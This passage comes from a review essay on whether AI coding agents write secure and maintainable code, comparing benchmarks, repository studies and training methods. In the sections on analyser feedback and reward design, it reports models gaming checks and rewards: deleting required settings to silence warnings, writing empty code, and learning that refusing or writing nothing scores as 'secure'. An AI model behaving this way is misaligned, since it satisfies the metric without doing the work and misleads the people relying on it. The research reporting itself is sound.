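SQL injection lets an attacker alter a database query. Cross-site scripting lets one user's text run as code in another user's browser, and log injection lets a user write false entries in a program's records.

Vonk suggests that different numbers of tasks per category might explain the mismatch. But the design Veracode described in spring has 80 tasks, 20 for each of the four types of flaw, so the average of the four scores should equal the overall rate. Even if all 18 models in the October round had scored 100% on cryptography and SQL injection, an overall 62% would require an average of (4 × 62 − 200)/2 = 24% on the other two. Veracode reports about 15%. So unless the design has changed, the two sets of figures can't come from the same results. Perhaps the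 breakdown also includes older models, in which case it is weak evidence about the newest ones.

If the tasks are still evenly divided, then by the same calculation a model with an overall score of 73% must pass at least 46% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. The leading models would then be far better at these hard flaws than the breakdown suggests.

Individual companies' scores also show a different pattern from the average. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in October 2025, so the new record of 73% is only one point higher, although the company's announcement gives the previous high as 68%. OpenAI's best scores have therefore barely moved in a year. Anthropic's have risen steeply, from 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 in that round to 62% for Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*),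 and then to 73%. With 80 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small changes could be luck, but a rise of 24 points is very unlikely to be.

### Why the two sources disagree

Kadam and Veracode disagree partly because they address different questions. Kadam asks whether stronger models do better, while Veracode's headline figure is an average across all the models it tested, including weak ones. That average can stay flat while the best models improve, and it can jump when the selection of models changes. The July round had 11 models and the October round had 18.

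The measuring tool matters at least as much. Kadam also ran static analysers on programs for 470 Python tasks, and they flagged 42.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's programs, only slightly fewer than the 44.8% to 48.7% for three smaller open-weight models. Counting unflagged programs as passes would give pass rates of about 51% to 57%, much like Veracode's. Yet on CWEval's exploit tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75% and the smaller models 45% to 49%. Some of that gap is because more of Claude Opus 5.5's programs work, but counting flagged programs seems to hide real differences between models.

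Kadam's evidence is therefore better for deciding whether more capable models write more secure code, and it shows that they do. Veracode's flat average is weak evidence against this. But both sources show that the strongest models still often write insecure code when nobody mentions security.

### Results that would change the picture

A fair study of whether code can be judged by its behaviour alone would follow teams that merge any patch that passes their tests, including attacks, timing runs and accessibility checks. Independent experts would then look for faults in that code and in code that people had reviewed as well as tested. If serious faults were no more common in the unreviewed code, tests would be enough for security, speed and accessibility. People would still have to read the code if reviewers kept catching serious faults that the tests had missed.

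Researchers could test whether agents need tidy code by writing tidy and messy versions of the same programs, with identical behaviour, and having strong agents make the same series of changes to both. Equal success rates, costs and numbers of new faults would support the developers who ignore structure, while a gap that persisted in the strongest agents would be evidence against their view. Researchers could test the idea that code is disposable by checking whether an agent can rebuild an established program from its tests and documentation without losing behaviour that users depend on.

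To test whether better models are enough, researchers would have to run successive models on the same unseen tasks, with prompts that don't ask for quality. For security, the claim would hold if the share of working programs that attackers can exploit kept falling towards zero, and fail if that share levelled off while models kept improving at everything else.

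## Is agents' code worse than people's in real projects?

Agents often write flawed code, but people do too, so counting the flaws in agents' code can't show that agents make software worse. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted flaws in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit's record named one of five AI coding tools as author or co-author. The researchers ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit and found that about 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. These commits introduced 484,366 issues in total, nearly 90% of them code smells. Of the issues the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version.

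The commits behind those totals removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). But they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for building a file path from possibly unsafe input, as the download function did.

Liu and colleagues have no figure for how long issues in people's code last, so we can't tell from their study whether 22.7% is high. They deliberately left out a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving any trace. This makes it hard to find code that is certainly human, and a bad baseline could bias the results.

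The ideal baseline would be the code people would have written for the same task, or the state the project would have reached without agents. Nobody can observe either in an ordinary project, so researchers use substitutes.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimated what would have happened in projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, if they had not adopted it. The study compared 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that had not, matched on programming language, age and recent activity. It followed both groups until August 2025.

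Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate how much the adopters would have changed anyway. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Average warnings per project (invented) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Did not adopt Cursor | 150 | 180 | × 1.2 |

Difference-in-differences assumes that without Cursor, the adopters' warnings would have grown by the same factor as the other projects', from 200 to 240. They actually reached 300, so the estimated effect is 300/240 = 1.25, or 25% more warnings. Comparing the adopters before and after gives a 50% increase, but that includes growth that would have happened anyway. Comparing the two groups in the "after" column gives 67%, but the adopters had more warnings to begin with.

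Adopters of Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they would have without it, but this gain disappeared after two months. The increases in analyser warnings and cognitive complexity lasted longer, averaging 30% and 42% after adoption. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

The warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they rise as a project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that accounts for codebase size and the previous month's level. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. They conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from writing more code, but code written with Cursor is also more complex in itself.

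That reading is plausible, but the two models are hard to reconcile. He and colleagues also list codebase size as a control in the first analysis, so size alone may not explain why the effect on warnings disappeared. The 9% is the effect within a single month, given the previous month's level, so it could build up over time.

The adopters and the matched projects followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the method's main assumption. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build many new features, in which case its code would have grown quickly anyway. The comparison group also used some AI, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to normal practice at the time.

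It is also unclear why the gain in speed disappeared. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the gain, by He and colleagues' estimates. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and used Cursor less.

### Pull requests from five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The people's pull requests come from 810 repositories that also received pull requests from agents. Kraishan checked whether projects reverted (undid) merged pull requests within 90 days.

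| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median lines changed | Merged ones reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions.

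The Codex result is weaker than it looks. The revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, but only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents combined come from the 810 shared repositories. So at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, and those projects may revert changes less often. The measure is also rough. Kraishan took each pull request's most-changed file and looked for later commits to it whose messages suggested a revert. This misses changes that someone undid without saying so, and it may count commits that undid something else.

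Kraishan also searched the added code for text patterns associated with eight types of security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, mainly because agents wrote fewer passwords and keys into the code. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were far longer, so a pattern had more chances to appear. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

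Pull request length also explains Claude Code's best result. Its pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's. Multiplying these rates by the median lengths gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a typical human one, so the burden on the project was about the same.

### AI-labelled code and older human code

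In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found AI-written code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 functions and other pieces of code, and 7,471 whole files, with human code of similar length from the same repository. The human code dates from before the repository's first AI-labelled commit, so it is less likely to include unlabelled AI code.

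The AI-written and human code had very similar structure. Many of the differences in complexity, nesting and size were statistically significant, but all were small. The AI-written code had 10.0 CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines, compared with 13.6 for the human code. About half of the alerts were for unused code, and excluding them reduces the gap from 26% to roughly 16%. The rate of high-risk alerts was almost identical (0.51 and 0.52), although the AI-written code had more of them in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

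The AI-written code also had a smaller share of duplicated lines (14%) than the human code (28%). Data from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, might suggest the opposite. According to Kadam's summary, the share of copied code has been rising while the share of code that developers move and reorganise has been falling. But GitClear compares periods, not authors, so the trend could have other causes, such as a change in the kinds of project it covers. Kadam treats it as industry data and not as evidence about any technique. The null result on duplication from He and colleagues doesn't support blaming agents either.

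Mao and colleagues' least favourable finding for agents is that developers changed AI-written code more often than human code over the next 90 days, although a minority of cases accounted for most of the extra work. The choice of baseline might explain the difference. They took the human code from stable periods, when a project was neither growing nor shrinking much, but the AI-written code could come from busier periods, when all code changes more.

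By contrast, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that developers modified agents' files less often than people's files, and that the changes were smaller. The agents' code may have been stable, but it may also have had few users, or developers may have left it alone because they found it hard to understand. The number of later changes is therefore a poor measure of quality unless researchers also know why developers made them.

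These records are more useful for showing who does the maintenance. In that study, people did about 83% of the maintenance on agents' files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 1,816 of 2,070 modifications to agents' code, or 87.7%. So at least in these projects, it still matters whether people can work with the code agents write.

### A trial with 75 developers

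An experiment can avoid many of these problems. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had one group of developers add a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. They then randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals.

| Result of the second task | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
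|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the trial is compatible with a large speedup or a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75. With that number, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations as reliably would take about 390 developers per group.

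The timings are also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of those who did had to estimate how long they had worked. CodeHealth is a product of Borg's employer, but the completion times don't depend on CodeHealth.

The trial randomly assigned who extended the code, but not who wrote it. In the first phase, the AI users already liked working with AI, and they included more Java beginners. Any difference in the second phase could therefore reflect who wrote the code as well as which tools they used, although Borg and colleagues adjusted for skill in part of their analysis. The trial ran in late 2024, and participants mostly used code completion and chat. None handed the whole task to an agent.

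Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the trial couldn't detect whether using AI leaves authors with a worse understanding of their own programs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) examines this. People who used an agent completed a first task more accurately than those who didn't, but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend that code without the agent, they did little better than the others, because the benefit of starting from better code was roughly cancelled out by understanding it less well. A quality score for the code alone would reflect only the first of these effects.

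### Biases in the comparisons

If some of the supposedly human code is really AI-written, the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a share u of the "human" code is secretly typical AI code. Then

measured gap = (1 − u) × true gap

so with u = 0.3, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. This can hide a difference but can't reverse it. How researchers detect AI use therefore matters. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the share of modifications made by people falls from 87.7% to 83.7% when the count includes commits that name an agent only as a co-author.

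Developers may also give AI the easier work. In Mao and colleagues' data, commits with AI-written code changed fewer files and lines. They were also less likely to fall in the 30 days before a release (62% versus 69% for human commits), when a mistake would do more damage. This makes AI-written code look better than it would if AI and people did the same tasks.

Reviewers also filter out much of the worst code before it can affect an agent's revert rate. Projects merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests in Kraishan's sample, compared with 76% of people's. At those rates, a project has to review about 233 pull requests to get 100 merged ones from Copilot, but only 131 to get 100 from people. So Copilot's revert rate was close to the human one only after much heavier filtering, and revert rates don't measure the time reviewers spend on that.

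The age of the data probably makes agents look worse. Kraishan's sample ends in July 2025 and the Cursor study's in August 2025, and ChatGPT wrote much of the code that Mao and colleagues found. In Kadam's tests, newer models produce more secure code with fewer warnings, so agents might do better if these studies were repeated today. But people might also review the code less carefully now because there is so much more of it.

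### Security, speed, accessibility and maintainability

The studies of real repositories don't show that agents' code is less secure than people's, but they rely on scanners and text patterns, which miss many flaws. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam cites, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. Kraishan notes that another user study partly conflicts with this one, and both predate today's agents. A convincing test would give agents and professional developers the same tasks and run the same attacks on both sets of programs, which none of these studies did.

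None of the repository studies timed the code, so no good comparison of speed in real projects exists. Kadam cites a result in which GPT-4's solutions to programming problems took 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions. But GPT-4 is very old, and reference solutions are often faster than what an ordinary programmer would write, so this result is weak evidence of whether agents are slowing down real software.

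Accessibility has the same gap. The older models in Suh and Malek's comparison did better than people overall, but only at rewriting existing pages written by people.

The evidence on maintainability is better but mixed. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference when human developers built on the code, while Patel and colleagues found that agents usually did somewhat worse building on agents' code than on human code for the same task. Mao and colleagues found almost no difference in structure, but the Cursor study found a lasting rise in complexity. These results are compatible if AI-written code is about as good as human code line by line but projects end up with much more of it. In that case the main risk is volume, since a team that doubles its output has about twice as much new code to review and maintain.

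## Is it enough to ask for quality?

A team can try to improve an agent's code by asking for quality. Agents clearly have a good deal of knowledge about it. Many of the agents that built websites for Huq and colleagues mentioned accessibility in their reasoning but never tested for it. Yao and colleagues point out that the software around a model often contains an instruction to make minimal changes, which discourages extra work. The hope is that a sentence in the prompt, a project instruction file or an analyser's report will get agents to apply their knowledge of quality.

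Earlier results partly support this view. Accessibility Skills raised accessibility scores, and quality instructions in SlopCodeBench produced cleaner first versions, but both often caused some loss of functionality.

### Requests in the prompt

Two older benchmarks tested whether models write better code when asked for quality. In *NoFunEval*, Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues asked 22 code models for qualities such as efficiency, security and maintainability, and found that the models "generally falter". Kadam notes that NoFunEval scored some edits by their similarity to a reference edit, so a good but different improvement scored badly. RACE's prompts included requirements about things like naming, length and comments. When a prompt contained five requirements, almost no model could meet them all and still write correct code. Both are now mainly of historical interest, but newer agents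 have a similar problem with combined requirements.

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web backend under different structural constraints. The backend has 19 operations, and 291 checks test its behaviour from outside. Every task names one of eight web frameworks. A task can also require a layered architecture, a particular database, and an ORM (a library that lets code handle database records as ordinary objects). The combinations give 80 tasks. Separate checks inspect the source to see whether the agent followed the constraints.

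The table averages the results for the eight pairings of model and agent software that passed more than half the checks when only a framework was specified.

| Constraints besides the framework | Average share of checks passed | Runs that passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 51% |
| One | 67% | 35% |
| Two | 53% | 18% |
| Three | 49% | 17% |

The agents mostly obeyed the constraints but wrote applications that didn't work. Runs that broke a constraint scored zero, but without that rule the average score still falls by 28 points, rather than 30. The most common faults were in the code that reads and writes data. On average, requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points and requiring SQLite by 14.3, compared with 9.1 for the layered architecture and at most 1.5 for an ORM.

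The database results are weaker evidence about quality requests than they seem. Without a database requirement, an agent can keep the data in memory, so the requirement also adds work. The loss of working features under the layered architecture is better evidence, because layers change only how the code is organised. All the models in the study are well behind current ones, and all the tasks use one familiar application. Current agents would probably lose fewer features, but the study shows that asking for better structure can result in fewer working features even when the agent complies.

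### Instructions for a whole project

Teams can avoid repeating their requests by putting them in an instruction file that the agent reads before each task. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that writes such guidance automatically. It collects rules from a project's documents and settings, infers others from patterns in the code, and looks for counterexamples before accepting them.

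One example comes from Jinja, a Python library whose contribution guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's functions, wrote tests and updated the function's documentation. Its patch passed all 171 functional checks but had no changelog entry. The rule was in the repository but not in the task description.

On 121 tasks with three models, RepoNorm's guidance raised compliance with project norms by 7% to 11%. For contribution requirements like the changelog entry, the gain was 32% to 45%. These are relative gains, so an agent that met half of the contribution requirements without the guidance would meet roughly 66% to 73% with it. Functional success also rose by 6 to 9 points, but this could be due to chance. General documentation of the codebase improved compliance less than explicit rules did.

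So instruction files work well for rules that a team can state and an agent can carry out. But the rules have to be right, and about 14% of the norms in a sample of RepoNorm's output were not. In a study of instruction files cited by He and colleagues, agents generally followed the instructions but didn't consistently solve more tasks.

### Feeding an analyser's report back to the model

A general request for secure code leaves the model to find the problems. An analyser can name a specific line and fault, and a feedback loop returns that report to the model. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, used two Python analysers, Bandit for security and Pylint for errors and style. Their loop works like this:

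1. The model writes a program, and the loop runs the analysers and the functional tests on it.
2. The loop picks a few warnings, favouring serious ones, and inserts each into the code beside the line it concerns.
3. The model rewrites the whole program to fix them. If the program failed a test, the prompt also includes the error.
4. The loop analyses and tests the new version, and keeps it only if its score is at least as good as the old one's.
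5. The process repeats until no warnings remain or ten rounds have passed.

The score is

f = −(total weight of the warnings) if every test passes, and −∞ otherwise

Each security warning subtracts 10 to 30 points from the score, and each Pylint warning subtracts 3. A working program with one medium security warning (20) and two Pylint warnings therefore scores −26.

Without the −∞ for failed tests, the best possible program would be an empty one, which has no warnings at all. Less extreme failures are easier to miss. In an example that Blyth and colleagues show, GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit objected to this line because it pastes the table's name into the query:

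```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
```

GPT-4o replaced the query with a standard defence, a placeholder that the database fills in safely:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

This gets rid of the warning, but SQLite accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new query always fails. Any test that counts the rows of a real table would catch the mistake.

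Over ten rounds with two warnings each, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41%. The share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%, so the loop didn't reduce warnings by breaking working code.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the code became much safer. Bandit both guided the loop and measured its success, and more than half of the final programs still failed their tests. When the old and new versions both fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight of warnings, so the gate offers no protection for those programs. The pass rate may have risen because the prompts included test errors rather than because of the analysers. 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the original.

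*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured success independently of the analyser. Its main method, Steering, runs an analyser after every line the model writes. If the analyser gives a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Steering doesn't require the code to pass any tests.

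On web backends from BaxBench, this reduced the share of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's applications that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. The specification required the server to accept connections from other machines, which the analyser treats as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first. Neither users nor attackers could then reach the server, so fewer attacks succeeded.

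On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, Steering raised the same model's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model reached 63.5% without an analyser by criticising and revising its own code, but this took about eleven times as many output tokens. Across all models and analyser-guided methods on RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an LLM judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. The judge's standard is uncertain, since two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, but a gap this large still suggests that many of the removed warnings had little to do with real security.

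### Comparing methods at equal cost

Ten rounds of revision also use far more model calls than one attempt, and a fair comparison has to give the simpler method the same number of calls. If each draft has a 40% chance of being free of serious warnings, four independent drafts have an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of including at least one clean draft. A revision method that uses four calls and produces clean code 75% of the time would therefore do better than a single draft but worse than writing four drafts and keeping the best.

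Kadam ran this comparison in October 2026. The main experiment tested ten techniques on four models (Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4) with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls, including calls for critiques and reviews. In the baseline, best-of-n, the model writes n solutions. A ranking rule discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the one with the fewest warnings, weighted by seriousness.

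Since the ranking rule uses warnings, Kadam relied mainly on four measures that don't: cognitive complexity, an LLM judge's rating, and the exploit tests in CWEval and BaxBench. Four measures on four models give 16 comparisons for each technique. The table compares six techniques with best-of-n, each using four calls. The last column gives maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines for Claude Opus 5.5's code, which had 21.4 with a single attempt and 15.3 with best-of-n.

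| Technique | Better than best-of-n | No significant difference | Worse | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 | 20.0 |
| Planning before coding | 3 | 5 | 8 | 18.7 |
| Analyser loop | 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Self-critique and revision | 1 | 7 | 8 | 20.5 |
| Separate reviewer | 3 | 9 | 4 | 17.8 |
| Retrieved style guides and secure examples | 3 | 9 | 4 | 17.3 |

Best-of-n matched or beat each of these techniques in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons. The analyser loop's code had by far the fewest warnings on all four models, but the judge rated it below best-of-n's on every one. Three other techniques trained the models further, and when they beat best-of-n, it was also mostly on warning counts.

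With only one call, adding a quality instruction increased maintainability warnings on all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. The tasks came from RACE and NoFunEval, and every prompt already named the desired quality, so this result shows that a second, general instruction didn't help but doesn't show whether the first request did. CWEval is a better test of asking because its prompts don't mention security. On CWEval, the instruction raised one model's score by 11 points and lowered the other three by 1 to 9.

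The techniques sometimes reduce correctness too. On DeepSWE, where each call is a complete agent run, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run but 66.2% with the analyser loop. Planning, self-critique and retrieval lowered its score by similar amounts. The other twelve models showed no such clear pattern, and no technique made a significant difference on programming contests too recent to be in any model's training data.

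Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimates, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, one was significantly better on its main measure, 22 were significantly worse and 43 showed no significant difference. If none of the techniques truly differed from best-of-n, about two would still appear significantly better by chance (66 × 0.025 ≈ 1.7), so the one success is weak evidence. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 produced code that triggered fewer warnings from an insecure-code detector than best-of-n did, but only six had a higher CWEval score.

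The other techniques may still be useful. The typical margin of error on CWEval was about 6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a gain of 3 or 4. The techniques also used different numbers of calls. When Kadam compared each family of techniques with a best-of-n run that used a similar number of calls, 19 of the 66 did better on every target measure, up from 16, but these counts ignore the margin of error. Most of the tasks were short functions, and a method that fails to improve those might still help an agent with a large project.

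Kadam, the study's only author, used a language model to screen the literature and extract the data, and reviewed its decisions. A colleague who couldn't see those decisions agreed with 91.4% of a sample based on titles and abstracts and 80.1% of a sample based on full texts. Mistakes in screening or extraction could affect which 66 techniques entered the comparison, but not the measured results. The main finding is also what one would expect if much of these techniques' benefit comes from having more attempts.

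Best-of-n is therefore a sensible baseline for a team, but it has limits. On both Gemma models, correctness on HumanEval+, an older set of short problems, fell as the number of drafts grew, because the ranking rule sometimes ranked a tidy but wrong answer above a correct one. Best-of-n also can't select for a quality that no draft has. If only 2% of drafts keep the download function inside its folder, four drafts have an 8% chance of including a safe one, and the ranking rule still has to rank it first.

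### Requirements the user doesn't know to request

All these methods need someone to name the quality, even if only by choosing the analyser. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), an essay on software assurance, distinguishes implicit context from tacit context. A reader could in principle infer implicit context from other information, and an agent might infer it from the project. Tacit context is not written down, and the client may never have put it into words, so the agent usually has to ask.

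Agents often miss requirements they could infer. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way of splitting text to Tiktoken, a library that converts text into tokens. The existing code repairs certain malformed characters before processing them, and a comment explains why. The agent left this repair out of its new code, but its patch still passed all 18 functional checks.

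Dente and colleagues used 20 more tasks to test whether agents could infer conventions from existing code. They removed features from working versions of their web application and asked agents to rebuild those features in code that already had a layered structure, a database and an ORM. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50% or 55% of attempts, depending on the agent software, and the three other models in 13% to 48%. The tasks have no version without conventions to infer, so it isn't clear how many failures were due to missed conventions and how many to the difficulty of the features.

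The evidence for asking the client is more direct. *SWE-Clar* uses 100 freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and lets the agent question a simulated client only before it starts coding. One copy of the agent builds the software, while another answers questions about what the client wants. Each of the nine models passed all the acceptance tests on between 39% and 67% of the jobs. GPT-6 Astra did best and also had the highest score on the questions, at 87.5%. Across the nine models, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.89).

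GPT-6 Astra's scores of 87.5% for understanding and 67% for building can't be compared directly. The first is an average over about five questions per task, with half marks for partial answers, while the second requires every test to pass. A model with an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five only 51% of the time, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra understood much more than it could build. GPT-6 Astra also helped to construct the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

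*ICAE-Bench* (2026) likewise has agents build projects from vague requests and lets them question a simulated user. The best of six models had an overall success rate of 38.2%. Here, recovering more of the missing information didn't reliably lead to correct software.

Neither benchmark settles whether agents will ask about quality. SWE-Clar's prompts explicitly require the agent to clarify missing details, so it doesn't show how often agents would ask unprompted. The requirements also come from conversations between real clients and freelancers, so the tests probably miss anything that neither the client nor the freelancer thought of.

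Many of these requirements are too obvious to need a question. For example, the download page shouldn't send out private files. Questions are more useful for choices that only the client can make, such as which data are private or how many reports the site will eventually hold. For the rest, the user depends on what the agent does by default.

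## Can training instil requirements nobody stated?

An agent's defaults come largely from its training, so model developers may be able to improve them by changing that training. Several training methods make models write code that triggers far fewer warnings. But developers can't measure every requirement a user might leave unstated, so they also need training on some qualities to improve others, and there is much less evidence that it does.

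### What a test-based reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from functional tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several programs for the same task and compares their rewards. A program with reward r gets the advantage

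A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes the download function four times. One version fails the tests and three pass, but only one of those three restricts downloads to the reports folder. All three passing versions get the same advantage, so training reinforces the two unsafe ones as much as the safe one.

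Tests can also favour a bad habit by accident. Suppose a model builds half its database queries by pasting in the user's text and half with safe placeholders. If the pasted versions pass 80% of the time and the others 70%, the average reward is 0.75. Pasted versions score 0.05 above that on average, so training gradually shifts the model towards them, even though no test checks how the queries are built.

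Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a large shift of this kind in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained small open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family on database tasks. When training rewarded only passing the tests, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that worked rose from 65% to 87%, while the share that a static detector judged safe fell from 88% to 6%. The number of evaluation tasks, out of 85, that had a program that both worked and was safe fell from 50 to three. The cause may be a small difference in pass rates like the one above, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

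The price of running an agent can add to the problem. For its SWE-2 model, Cognition used the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise, C is the run's cost and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the definition of success ignores accessibility, an agent that spends extra steps checking its labels gets a slightly lower reward than one that doesn't bother. Cognition also added instruction-following requirements to its training tasks and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make the automatic checks stricter. The first of these presumably teaches obedience to stated requirements. The second could help with unstated ones, depending on what the stricter checks cover.

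On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 scored about 6 points higher than Kimi K3, the model Cognition started from. It also gained 4.5 points on DeepSWE, which grades only whether code works. FrontierCode scores combine function and quality, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain was in quality.

### Other ways to train for quality

Developers can give a model information about quality in several ways:

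- With curated examples, the model learns to imitate good code. SafeCoder, which appeared earlier, mainly works this way.
- With preference pairs, the model sees a good and a bad version of the same program and learns to make the good one more likely than the bad one.
- With rewards from tools, an analyser, an exploit test or a profiler (a tool that measures time and memory) scores each new program.
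- With learned rewards, another model does the scoring. It may have learned from labelled code, or it may be an LLM judge with a rubric.

Training on example solutions or preference pairs can teach a model only what people collected in the data. Training with a reward lets the model try solutions nobody wrote down, which may be better code or may only earn a higher reward.

### When an empty file beats working code

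Suppose a developer scores programs by adding the share of tests each one passes to a quality score of 1 − warnings/5. Program A passes every test but has four warnings, B passes 80% of the tests and has no warnings, and C is an empty file.

| Program | Tests passed | Warnings | Tests plus quality | Quality only | Zero unless every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
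| B | 80% | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The broken program B gets a higher sum than the working program A. On quality alone, B ties with the empty file. Changing the weights puts A ahead only if the tests count for more than 80% of the total. At exactly 80%, A and B both score 0.84.

The last column fixes the ranking by rewarding quality only in programs that work. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend a similar rule for preference-based rewards, so that a pleasant style can't compensate for a failed test. But with only these three programs in the group, GRPO gives A a large positive advantage and reinforces its warnings along with everything else. Under this rule, the model learns about quality only when at least two attempts pass and differ in quality. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the model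 learns nothing from the task.

Models do exploit such rewards. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a quality-only reward led the model to write empty code or comments. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, found that their model learned that writing no code is always "secure". They then gave full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals, because some of their training requests were malicious. Insecure code received no reward, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of writing code that passes the analyser is below 0.8. Although this could encourage the model to refuse hard but legitimate tasks, it didn't on their benchmark of 589 harmless requests, where the share answered with secure code rose from 83.9% to 97.3%.

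A reward can also give partial credit for progress towards a working program. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems with a reward that was 60% function and 40% security, as judged by the Bandit analyser. A program scored 0.2 for function if its syntax was valid, 0.4 if it also ran without an error and 0.6 if it also printed anything, with the rest for passing tests. By this formula, an empty file with full marks for security scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, more than the 0.60 of a perfect program with the worst security score.

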